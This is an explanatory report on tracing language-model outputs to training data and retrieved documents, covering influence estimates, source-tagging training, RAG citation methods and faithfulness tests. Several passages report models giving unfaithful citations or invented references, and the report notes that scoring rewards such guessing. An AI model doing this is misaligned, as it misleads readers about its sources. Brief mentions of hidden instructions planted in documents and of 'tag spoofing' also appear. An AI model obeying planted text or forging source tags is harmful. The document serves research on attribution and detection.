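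| Form of the question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Replaced words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel's average gain of almost 15 points over the best existing methods is substantial, particularly since it was trained on one set of articles and tested on questions about another. But it still missed the source of more than four in five answers to indirect questions. It also had to choose from only thousands of articles and variants, whereas a real training set has billions of documents.

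The invented facts make the test fairer and easier to interpret than one using real training data. They appear only in these articles and their variants, so the model almost certainly learned a correct answer from the article that supports it. With real training data, a supporting document may have played no part in the answer. Li and colleagues therefore describe a high rank as evidence of support within the collection and warn against reading it as proof of cause.

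### Whether a single source exists

A better method can't trace an answer to a single document if no single document is responsible for it. Grosse and colleagues found signs that such answers are common. On their scale, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage in the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight questions whose scores they plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, which would raise the probability by about 11%. Making an improbable sentence probable takes a far larger increase, so they conclude that the model learned these answers from many examples together.

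In the 22-billion-weight model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. But 1% of the millions of passages scanned is still tens of thousands. Influence on style may be more spread out than influence on facts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that several training samples typically influence a text's style.

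All these figures are estimates and share the weaknesses of the methods used to produce them. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, *Nature Communications*, August 2026) describes a way to remove training data exactly from diffusion models, which produce images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

Their model is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separate components, each trained on only part of the data. With four components, for example, the researchers can assign each of six artists a different pair. The first artist's pictures go to components 1 and 2, the second's to 1 and 3, and so on. To remove the first artist, they switch off components 1 and 2. The remaining components were not trained on that artist's work, and every other artist's work was used to train at least one of them. Twenty-two components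 provide enough combinations for more than 700,000 artists or images.

The researchers generate an image. Then, for each unit of data, they remove only that unit and generate the image again from the same random noise and prompt. The largest difference between the original and any of the alternatives is the image's "counterfactual radius". A small radius means that no single removal changes the image much. In one demonstration, they used public-domain art by 744 artists and produced 744 alternative versions of a single image, each with a different artist's work removed from the data.

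They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. As the training set grew, the average radius shrank, roughly following a power law. They call this pattern "attribution decay", and it appeared whether a unit was one picture, all the pictures of one person or all the work of one artist. In a set of simplified black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images had a radius of exactly zero, so removing any one training image left every pixel the same.

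The decay remained when Dai and Gifford divided the digits into 96 groups, so that each removal took out the same proportion of the training set whatever its size. The decay therefore can't be explained only by one image being a smaller share of a larger set. They also checked the ensemble method against ordinary retraining, using 1,282 separate models, but only with up to 1,024 images, so the results for larger training sets depend on the ensembles. Many components of an ensemble are trained without a given image, which could make the ensemble less prone to copying than an ordinary model.

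Attribution decay also undermines the common practice of judging influence by resemblance. One image from a model trained on 50,000 artworks looked most like *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When the researchers removed all of Jones's work, the model produced nearly the same image. With a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the artist whose work most resembled the generated image changed that image considerably.

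### What would carry over to text

*When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's account of the study, describes it as an open question whether the decay also occurs in large language models. Dai and Gifford think it probably extends to other kinds of model. They conjecture that the features a model relies on recur throughout the training data, so other examples fill the gap when one disappears. This redundancy is a property of the data, so it does not depend on the kind of model.

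Grammar, stock phrases and well-known facts appear in enormous numbers of documents. The deletion experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues fits the conjecture. Their model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of the facts that Wikipedia supported well right. After they removed the sentences mentioning both parts of a fact, the figure fell by only 3.2 points. This drop somewhat understates the loss, because the deletions also removed wrong answers that had been competing with right ones. For instance, a model trained without mentions of Warsaw could correctly pick Prague as the Czech capital.

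The conjecture is less convincing for the long tail, the large share of text made up of items that each appear only once or a few times. If a date appears on only one archive page, a model trained without that page can produce the date only by chance. The invented articles in *DataDignity* contain thousands of facts like this. The radius would also need a new definition for text, because a slight change to an image usually leaves it looking much the same, but changing "1931" to "1934" alters one token and makes a true sentence false.

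Dai and Gifford add that their results describe averages. Even image generators trained on about a billion pictures have produced near-identical copies of individual pictures, at a rate of about one in a million.

### One sentence in 500 documents

Suppose that 500 web pages quote the same 30-word inscription from the Aldermoor Bridge. For the sake of illustration, let the probability that a model recites the whole inscription from its opening words be n/(n + 25), where n is the number of pages in the training data that contain it. (The curve is invented. The section "What raises and lowers memorisation" covers the measured effect of repetition.)

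With all 500 pages, the probability is 95.24%. Removing any one of them lowers it to 95.23%, so by a leave-one-out test, none of them matters. The 500 individual effects add up to less than 5 percentage points, yet if the developer removes all 500 pages, the probability falls to zero. The model learned the inscription from these pages and reproduces it word for word, but the output can't be attributed to any one of them.

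*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much better models do on a document when it was in their training data than when it was not. Among frequently repeated documents, this difference tended to be smaller the more near-duplicates a document had, with a correlation of −0.39. The models trained without the document had usually still seen a copy. In contrast, measures based on word-for-word overlap with the model's output rise with the number of copies.

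A model's output can therefore be an outright copy of a document's text even when that document has zero individual influence. Zero influence shows that the document is replaceable, perhaps because its content is common knowledge or because hundreds of other pages contain the same words.

Testing groups of documents gives a better answer if someone knows which documents belong together. Dai and Gifford (2024) did not remove several sources at once, which they list as a limitation in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, an earlier version of their work. Removing everything by one artist still leaves other people's imitations in place. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai says that a model trained without David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might still produce something like it from parodies and glimpses of the painting in other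 images.

Another approach is to divide the credit among the sources. The Shapley value, which Creative Commons describes for documents that a system retrieves, averages what each source adds across many combinations of sources. In the bridge example, each page would receive 0.19 percentage points, about twenty times its leave-one-out effect, and the shares would add up to the full 95 points. Applying this to training data means retraining on many different subsets, which is even less practical than leaving out one document at a time. The page that first published the inscription would also receive no more credit than each of the 499 pages that copied it.

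The distinction matters in copyright disputes, where a claimant normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly" refutes access. That inference can fail in a case like the inscription, where a developer could demonstrate that removing any one page changes nothing, even though the model recites the text in full. Grimmelmann told MIT that technologists and courts will need other ways to assess copying. A text search would work for the inscription. It would find the matching pages in seconds, though it wouldn't show which of them the model learned the words from.

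## Training a model to name its own sources

Tracing an answer to its sources is hard partly because training leaves no record of which sources the model learned from. A developer can label the training text with its sources and see whether the model learns the labels. This directly tests the claim that mixing documents in shared weights always erases their origin. If the claim is true, the labels should make no difference.

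Few researchers have tried to train a model to name its own sources. The 2025 survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* covers 25 studies of attribution from a model's weights alone, and 18 of them tested models without changing the architecture or the training data.

### Attaching a label to each document

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) first generated 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

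The training had two stages:

1. The researchers took TinyLlama, a finished model with 1.1 billion weights, and continued its training on the documents with their identifiers inserted. The model learns an identifier like any other text, so the loss includes the term −log p_θ(identifier | preceding text). Gao and colleagues left this term out when they trained with domain names.
2. They then trained the model on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by the identifier of its source. This stage taught the model to cite when asked.

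The test questions came from the other half, whose identifiers the model had seen only in the first stage. A program restricted the model's citations to identifiers that existed.

The model cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that it had linked the identifier to the whole document, whereas a question supplies only one fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of source was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. There were too many possible identifiers for chance to explain this, so a model can learn where a fact came from even though its weights mix all the documents together.

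Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. A version that used less compute placed the identifier once, at the end, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents, rather than reordering sentences, improved its answers but not its citations.

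### From invented biographies to real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents written after the models' original training. They used titles as labels and again allowed only titles from the collection.

The simplest method, passive indexing, puts the document's title at the end of each passage. Active indexing adds practice text written by other language models. Some of this text consists of questions about the contents of a named document, which train the model to go from source to fact. The rest consists of questions that draw on several documents, with answers that give a title after each claim, which train it to go from fact to source. The practice text added 2.75 billion tokens to a collection of 390 million.

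The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were right, for the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as right if an automatic checker found that the document supported the claim. For the other two, the citation had to name the document the question came from.

| Source of the questions | No indexing | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
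|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Fictional documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

Active indexing helped everywhere, but at least two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. A more capable model doesn't acquire the skill automatically. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered far more of the questions about scientific papers correctly, yet none of its citations for them were right. (It had a harder task, because Huang and colleagues could not restrict it to titles in the collection.)

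Passive indexing failed because learning to match a document to its title did not teach the model to match a fact to its source document. Given a complete fictional document, the passively trained model produced the right title 27.0% of the time, and more passes through the same text raised this to 74.6%. But when the model was given only a question and its own answer, the extra passes lowered its accuracy from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, accuracy was 95.2% for complete documents and 54.2% for answers.

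Titles often reveal a document's subject, so the model might have guessed the most fitting one. To check, the researchers trained a model on the fictional documents alone and compared each answer with all 6,822 titles. On average, 207 other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct one did. The model's precision was 46.7% overall and still about 40% in the cases where resemblance helped least, so it had learned real links between facts and titles.

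### Tags for whole datasets

*DebugLM* attaches labels to datasets instead of documents. Its developers trained two models with 8 billion weights on five datasets, covering subjects such as medical advice and invented authors, and gave each dataset a tag. Each training example appears in two versions. One is the ordinary prompt and answer. The other has a special marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. The total loss is

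L = L_standard + β · L_debug

where L_debug is the loss on the tagged version and β sets how much it counts. After training, a developer who puts the marker before a prompt gets an answer with a tag, while other users see only the answer.

Both models gave the right tag for about 96% of new questions. The developers also used another model to write 576 questions that asked about the invented authors from new angles, and both models tagged all of them correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 576 questions came from one dataset and had the same correct tag. A harder test replaced that dataset's single tag with 199, one for each author. The models still outperformed methods that compared their answers with the training text.

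### What a correct label shows

A model can predict the right label from the subject of a question without that source having caused the answer.

*DebugLM* describes a separate classifier, with 1 billion weights, trained to identify the dataset behind each answer. The classifier had written none of the answers, but it was right about 98% of the time for one model and 99% for the other, slightly better than the models did on their own output. So the tags can be accurate without reflecting how the model produced its answer.

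Another of their tests used questions that required facts from two sources. Each model answered each question ten times and succeeded if both correct tags appeared somewhere in the ten outputs. The models succeeded more than 99% of the time, but only 30% of one model's answers and 21% of the other's were correct. They could identify the relevant sources even when they couldn't use them to answer the question.

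Huang and colleagues saw something similar with a small Llama model trained to cite but without indexing. It named the right Wikipedia article for 59.6% of a set of trivia questions but answered only 34.7% correctly. Wikipedia's titles are mostly names of people, places and things, so the model could often guess the article from the question.

A model can also answer correctly but cite the wrong source. One of their models, asked for the date of the last game in Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season, correctly answered 19 May but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen". The date came from a fictional document about intramural sports, which the model must have learned from but did not cite.

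A correct label reliably identifies the document that taught the model a fact only when no other document contains that fact, as in the experiments with invented facts. *DebugLM* also warns of "tag spoofing", in which someone trains a model to attach a respected source's tag to fabricated claims.

### Building the sources into the prediction

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, tried to make the link to training data part of the calculation that produces each token. It announced the method in December 2025 and published a fuller paper with Harvard researchers in July 2026.

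Just before an ordinary model predicts a token, it has summarised the context in a list of numbers, the hidden state z. A matrix W turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. PRISM, the Guide Labs method, first compares z with a bank of learned patterns called prototypes. It keeps the most similar ones and rewrites z as a weighted sum of them plus a remainder r. The scores are then

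Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢWpᵢ, summed over the active prototypes

where pᵢ is a prototype and aᵢ measures its similarity to z. The largest model had 16,384 prototypes and, in its main version, used at most 32 for each token. During training, extra terms in the loss pull each prototype towards hidden states produced by real training text. A later scan of the data lists the passages closest to each prototype.

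Each prototype's contribution to a score is exact and is computed in the same forward pass (one run of the model) that predicts the token. The link between a prototype and its training passages is less exact because it is based on similarity. For example, one prototype responds to text like "The Riverwalk in San" and favours Francisco, Diego and Antonio. This shows that the model is completing a place name, but it doesn't identify the page from which the model learned that the River Walk is in San Antonio.

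The performance figures come from the models' developer. Ley and Adebayo (2025), in *PRISM*, reported that models with 130 million to 1.6 billion weights stayed within 5% of ordinary models on validation loss and benchmarks, and took less than 2% longer to train. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, reported a gap of at most 2.5 percentage points in average benchmark accuracy. The performance gap depended on the training text. The largest PRISM model matched an ordinary model of the same size when trained on one collection, but on another it scored 47.3% against 49.7% and caught up only after training on five times as much text.

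The prototypes also estimate influence about 500 times faster than EK-FAC. Ley and colleagues checked these estimates mainly against EK-FAC's rankings, which are also estimates, and they call retraining studies an important next step.

Guide Labs' larger model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and uses a different design based on human-readable concepts. The company's February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presented it as the first interpretable model able to trace any token to its training data. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* describes matching outputs to the closest of 11 billion pieces of training text and says the documents found this way "shaped" the output.

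The technical paper from August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), makes a more modest claim. Steerling-8B converts a passage's internal representation into a search query and looks for similar text in an index that a different model built. The paper calls this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". The tracing can therefore find related training text, but it doesn't show that the text caused the output.

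### Switching one source off

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) came closer to a causal test in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Part of each layer consists of 500 shared neurons (small units of the network) and a pool of 8,000 others. The shared neurons are active for every article. When the model trains on an article, the article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are also active.

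A fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's 100 neurons. The shared neurons also receive updates from millions of other articles, which interfere with learning the fact. The article's own neurons receive far less interference, so they learn the fact first, leaving little for the shared neurons to learn. Facts that recur across articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

To remove an article, a developer stops using its set of neurons. In the tests, the model then lost most facts unique to the removed articles but kept those that other articles also contained. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the removed articles, and general performance was about equal to a standard model's.

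This is strong evidence that training can combine documents in shared weights and still keep their contributions separable. It also supports OpenMined's proposal to keep common skills separate from source-specific facts, at least for a small model and an orderly collection like Wikipedia. However, the model's output doesn't show which article it used. In the tests, the researchers knew the article and activated its neurons themselves. To attribute an unfamiliar answer, someone would have to find likely sources, perhaps with a text search, and then switch off each source's neurons in turn.

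### Claims with thousands of sources

Suppose 500 pages quote the inscription on the Aldermoor Bridge, and a developer gives each page its own label. Training pushes the model to match the frequencies in its data, so after reciting the inscription it should ideally give each label a probability of 1/500. Any of these labels would identify a page that supports the quotation, but the choice among them is arbitrary. If the labels name websites instead, and one site hosts 300 of the pages, the model should name that site 60% of the time, even if the inscription first appeared elsewhere.

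A model could learn to list several sources, but the list wouldn't show which ones influenced its output. Switching off neurons doesn't show this either, because the model retains a fact found in many articles when any one of them is removed.

*DebugLM* leaves open whether tags can work for millions of overlapping sources, because the model might run out of capacity or confuse one tag with another. Smaller experiments show signs of such difficulties. Khalifa and colleagues found that documents with more facts were harder to cite. In *Cite Pretrain*, precision on the fictional documents was 46.7% when the model was trained only on them and 24.4% when it was also trained on the other three collections, though other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

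The amount of practice text needed is another obstacle. Active indexing generated about seven tokens of practice text for every original token, so a training set of 10 trillion tokens would need about 70 trillion more. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. The limits may also change as models grow. Huang and colleagues found that larger models cited better, and that precision was still rising when the practice text reached 16 times the size of the original collection.

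### Why a finished model can't recover its sources

All these methods depend on how the model is trained. Tags and identifiers require training on labelled text, and the separate neurons have to be in place while the model learns. Ley and colleagues tried adding prototypes to a finished model and training it further. The prototypes' average similarity to real training examples reached at most 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.99 when the model had them from the start.

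A developer can still teach a finished model to cite by training it further on labelled documents, as both *Cite Pretrain* and the experiment with invented biographies did. This changes the weights, so users who have access only to a company's finished product can't do it. It also creates new associations without recovering where the model learned what it already knew. If a model first learned the date of the Aldermoor Bridge from a tourist guide, further training on a labelled page from the county archive could teach it to cite the archive instead.

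## How models cite documents they are given

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a model writes its answer from them. This lets a developer get citations from the model without changing its weights. The system already has the documents' addresses, so the model only needs to indicate which document supports each claim.

### From question to cited answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* describes a typical system that uses Wikipedia and Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained for this kind of work.

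1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks of 100 tokens and puts the page's title at the front of each.
2. The user's question becomes a search query. In some systems the model rewrites it first.
3. A keyword search finds the 30 best-matching chunks. A slower program reorders them by meaning, and the top five go into the context, each with a number.
4. The model writes the answer and puts chunk numbers next to the claims they support. Command R+ does this in stages. It predicts which chunks are relevant and which to cite, drafts the answer without citations, then writes it again with them.
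5. An ordinary program can then look up each number and turn it into a link.

The titles matter because a chunk that begins "It opened in 1931" doesn't identify what opened. Errors in the early steps also affect the final citations. If the search misses the county archive's page on the Aldermoor Bridge, the model can't cite it.

### Who writes the quotation

Many systems also show the passage behind each claim. Claude has an optional feature that copies the passage from the document. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, the feature divides documents into single sentences unless the developer has divided them differently, and it gives the location of each quotation. For example, if a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a claim about the sky comes with the second sentence and its position, characters 20 to 36.

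Anthropic said in a May 2026 version of the page that, because the program extracts the quotation, citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This doesn't guarantee that the model will cite everything it should. In the current version, Anthropic tells developers who extract specific facts from a document to check that each fact has a citation.

The French company Pleias has its models write the quotations themselves. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two small models, with about 350 million and 1 billion weights, that put a quotation and a source number after each claim, in tags modelled on Wikipedia's. The models can shorten a quotation to the relevant words. Langlais and colleagues found Anthropic's chunks impractical because some were as long as a paragraph and slow to check.

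The models were trained on about 3 million artificial examples, and invented citations were filtered out. But a quotation is still a prediction, so, as Creative Commons points out, it isn't fully guaranteed to match the source. A developer could fix this with a text search that rejects any quotation missing from the document.

Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives RARR and Google's LaMDA as examples. The model can then write freely, but a document found later can't have influenced the answer.

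A source that a model chooses after writing its answer can still support that answer, but whether citing afterwards finds better support depends on the model. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compares citing afterwards with citing earlier, using F1, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the right sources and penalises wrong ones. With a Qwen model, citing afterwards lowered the score for choosing documents from 58.1 to 49.3 but raised the score for choosing passages within them from 6.2 to 24.2. With Google's Gemma, it raised the document score from 36.6 to 43.4 but lowered the passage score from 28.8 to 20.9.

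| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program inserts the quotation | The quoted words are in the document | They may not support the claim |
| The model writes the quotation | Nothing, unless a program checks the wording | The model may alter or invent the words |
| The program finds a source afterwards | The source exists | It may not support the claim, and it played no part in the answer |

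Even with an accurate quotation, the reader still has to work out how the claim follows from it. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find the source sentences behind each sentence of a finished text and label the relationship as quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference or something else. A reader can check a quotation by comparing words, but checking an inference takes judgement. GPT-4o drafted the labels, and eight graduate students spent about 510 hours correcting them and adding sources the model had missed.

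### Citation recall and precision

Researchers commonly score citations with two percentages:

citation recall = sentences supported by their citations ÷ all sentences

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

People can make these judgements, but doing so is slow. According to *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), a 2023 benchmark called ALCE introduced automated versions of them that use an entailment model, a program that checks whether one text follows from another.

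Suppose a system gives this invented four-sentence answer about the Aldermoor Bridge:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | County archive, tourist guide | Both do |
| Its engineer also designed the Linford Viaduct. | Biography | Yes |
| It cost £84,000. | County archive | No, the page gives no cost |
| It is the longest bridge in the county. | None | No source given |

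Two of the four sentences have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. This simple version scores each citation separately, so it would wrongly penalise two sources that support a sentence only together.

High scores don't guarantee a useful answer. Deleting the last two sentences would raise both scores to 100%, though the reader would learn less. Citations for trivial details can also inflate precision. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* describes an answer to a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer had five citations for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months".

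### Measuring which passages mattered

Recall and precision measure corroboration. To find out which parts of the context contributed to an answer, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite*, remove random parts and measure the effect:

1. Divide the context into d pieces, usually sentences.
2. Make n random versions of the context, keeping each piece with a probability of one half. For each version, record a list v in which vᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is missing.
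3. Run the model on each version and record f(v), the probability it gives to the original answer. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds, ln(f(v) / (1 − f(v))), which can take any value, and fit a linear formula to the results:

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, summed over i = 1 to d

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, chooses b and the weights w to minimise

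average squared error + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Each wᵢ is the score for piece i, not one of the language model's weights. The term with λ penalises large scores and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it means 32 versions are typically enough. The same 32 runs can also be used to score any single sentence of the answer.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about January weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. ContextCite gave its highest scores to a sentence about McMurdo Station (58.1) and one about the Antarctic Peninsula (33.9), and the next highest score was 3.06. The McMurdo sentence gives average temperatures of −26°C in August and −3°C in January, but the model gave both figures as the range for January. ContextCite still identified the sentence behind the error, whereas a search for sentences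 that support the model's claim should find none.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two models on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. Using 32 versions of the context, it matched or beat the alternatives they compared, including removing one sentence at a time and measuring the model's attention to each sentence. When they hid instructions in documents to make the model give a particular answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as most influential more than 95% of the time.

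ContextCite works less well when the context repeats information. Suppose two passages both give the bridge's opening date, and the probability of the answer "1931" is 95% with either or both passages but 5% with neither. Removing one passage from the full context changes nothing, so a leave-one-out test gives both a score of zero. ContextCite also tests versions of the context that lack both, and (ignoring the penalty) it gives each passage a better score of 2.9. But its linear formula then predicts a probability of 19% with neither passage, instead of the true 5%. With ten such passages, each would score only about 0.01, because a random half of the context nearly always includes at least one of them.

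Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such cases to cause problems and suggest testing the formula on versions left out of the fitting. They also point out that a sentence can depend on the context indirectly. In the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the first sentence, so the method may find no source for the age.

Attributing an answer this way takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it. AttriBoT, a variant of the leave-one-out test that needs less compute, first removes large blocks of text and then, as Creative Commons describes it, "zooms in" on smaller ones. If 100 passages were split into ten blocks of ten and only one block mattered, this would take 20 runs instead of 100.

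### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a document that was in the context and causally affected the statement. In Worledge and colleagues' terms, a faithful citation is both corroborative and contributive. Citing the archive page for a date that the model would have given without it is correct but not faithful.

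In the paper, Jonas Wallat and colleagues tested for this by having Command R+ answer questions with citations. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked again. The phrase alone is not evidence for anything, so a model that cites sources for their content shouldn't cite the altered document. Where the new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document came from an unrelated search, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

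Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that used the same context without the planted words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still in the context.

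In the control, without the planted words, documents that the model had already cited for another sentence were cited somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the test had selected them for being cited. The rate of 79% to 90% after planting therefore does not show unfaithful citation. For relevant documents the model had not cited, planting caused a citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on one based on web pages.

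These experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from the model's weights. The model may have learned Ledger's name from the article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also accept that the model might be following its instructions, because the altered passage contains the words.

Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B decides whether to add a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant sentence in the context. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this affected the model's choice between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

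The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the same name, in this case "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, though one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss could also change the citations almost independently of the answers. When they strengthened the relevant parts of the network by 20%, they restored over 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on the answers' accuracy.

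One study concludes that citing can run in parallel with answering. The evidence is good for short questions with a single document, but the study covered only one model.

### Detecting answers that came from the weights

Abbas and colleagues changed dates in the retrieved passages to see which answers came from the model's weights. They then tested whether other methods could identify those answers without asking the question again. They scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen claim from the weights as more suspicious than one from the passages, so guessing would score 50%.

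Entailment models, the usual tool for checking citations, scored 51% on average. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the check itself, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use, but in this experiment the altered passages contradicted the claims made from memory, so a good entailment model should have caught them. For example, one model correctly dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 but cited passages in which the date had been changed to 1866. The result therefore shows that the entailment models were poor at noticing changed dates.

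ContextCite also scored 51% on the only model they tested it with. They think redundancy is the cause here too, because the model can often get the same date from its weights or another passage.

The best methods compared the model's predictions at the date itself with and without the passages, and scored 79% on average. But fewer than half of the claims that one of these methods flagged as coming from the weights actually did, partly because such claims were rare. The method was also better at detecting whether the model could give a date from its weights than whether it had done so. Qwen2.5-7B could give the date without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of those.

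The experiment also showed how difficult it is to measure faithfulness. At first the researchers changed dates in the body of each passage but not in its title, where a model could still read the true date. Correcting this mistake lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

### What retrieval records and what it leaves out

Information about sources is lost in training, but a retrieval system records where the text in the model's context came from, and readers can check that record.

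But the model's weights also contribute to every answer, in ways the record doesn't show. They determine how the model interprets a passage, as in the McMurdo example, and can supply facts too. In the experiment with altered dates, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the false date and objected to it in about a quarter of all cases. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it gave the altered date, 2029, with citations, and added that the dates seemed too late and might be an error. The date came from the passages, but the objection drew on knowledge in the weights, for which the model had no source to cite.

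Developers can reduce the weights' contribution by using a smaller model, which stores fewer facts. In the Qwen family, 1.2% of the smallest model's claims came from its weights, compared with 13.3% of the largest model's. However, the smallest model cited a source for only about one claim in eight. Pleias designed its small models to work from supplied sources, but they too can go wrong when a source lacks the answer. When a Pleias model was asked who the chess player Magnus Carlsen's wife is and given sources that didn't mention her, it gave general facts about Carlsen instead of saying that the information was missing.

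Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or give no citation. Readers would then know which claims did not come from the documents the model was given. To find out where the model learned those claims, someone would still have to trace them through the training data.

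## How often citations hold up in practice

A model without retrieval has no fetched documents to cite, but it will usually still supply references if a user asks for them. Some of the works it cites don't exist.

### References written from memory

References have a highly predictable form and are common in training text, so a model learns that surnames come first, that a year follows, and that a paper about bridges probably appeared in an engineering journal. The details of a particular reference are much harder to learn, because a paper's subject doesn't determine who wrote it, and the authors' names may appear next to the title in only a few documents. If the model hasn't learned these details, it can fill in probable ones, and the result looks just like a correct reference.

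Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The titles were plausible for someone in his field, but every title and year was wrong.

An invented reference can also have real parts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a check of research papers on computing education, describes one that combined a real paper's title and venue with the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. In a larger study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when apparently invented references named real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references. One would expect this if models fill gaps with probable names, since well-known researchers appear most often in training text.

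Between 2023 and 2025, several research groups asked models to suggest references and counted how many were invented. According to Zhao and colleagues, the rates ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%, depending on the model and the date.

### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors both to facts that are too rare to learn and to the usual way of scoring models, which rewards guessing.

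The argument about rare facts uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the probability that the next observation will be new. Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further questions about birthdays should concern people whose birthday the text never gives. A base model, which has completed only the first stage of training, can only guess those birthdays, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

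*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an early version of this result. The 2025 version also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

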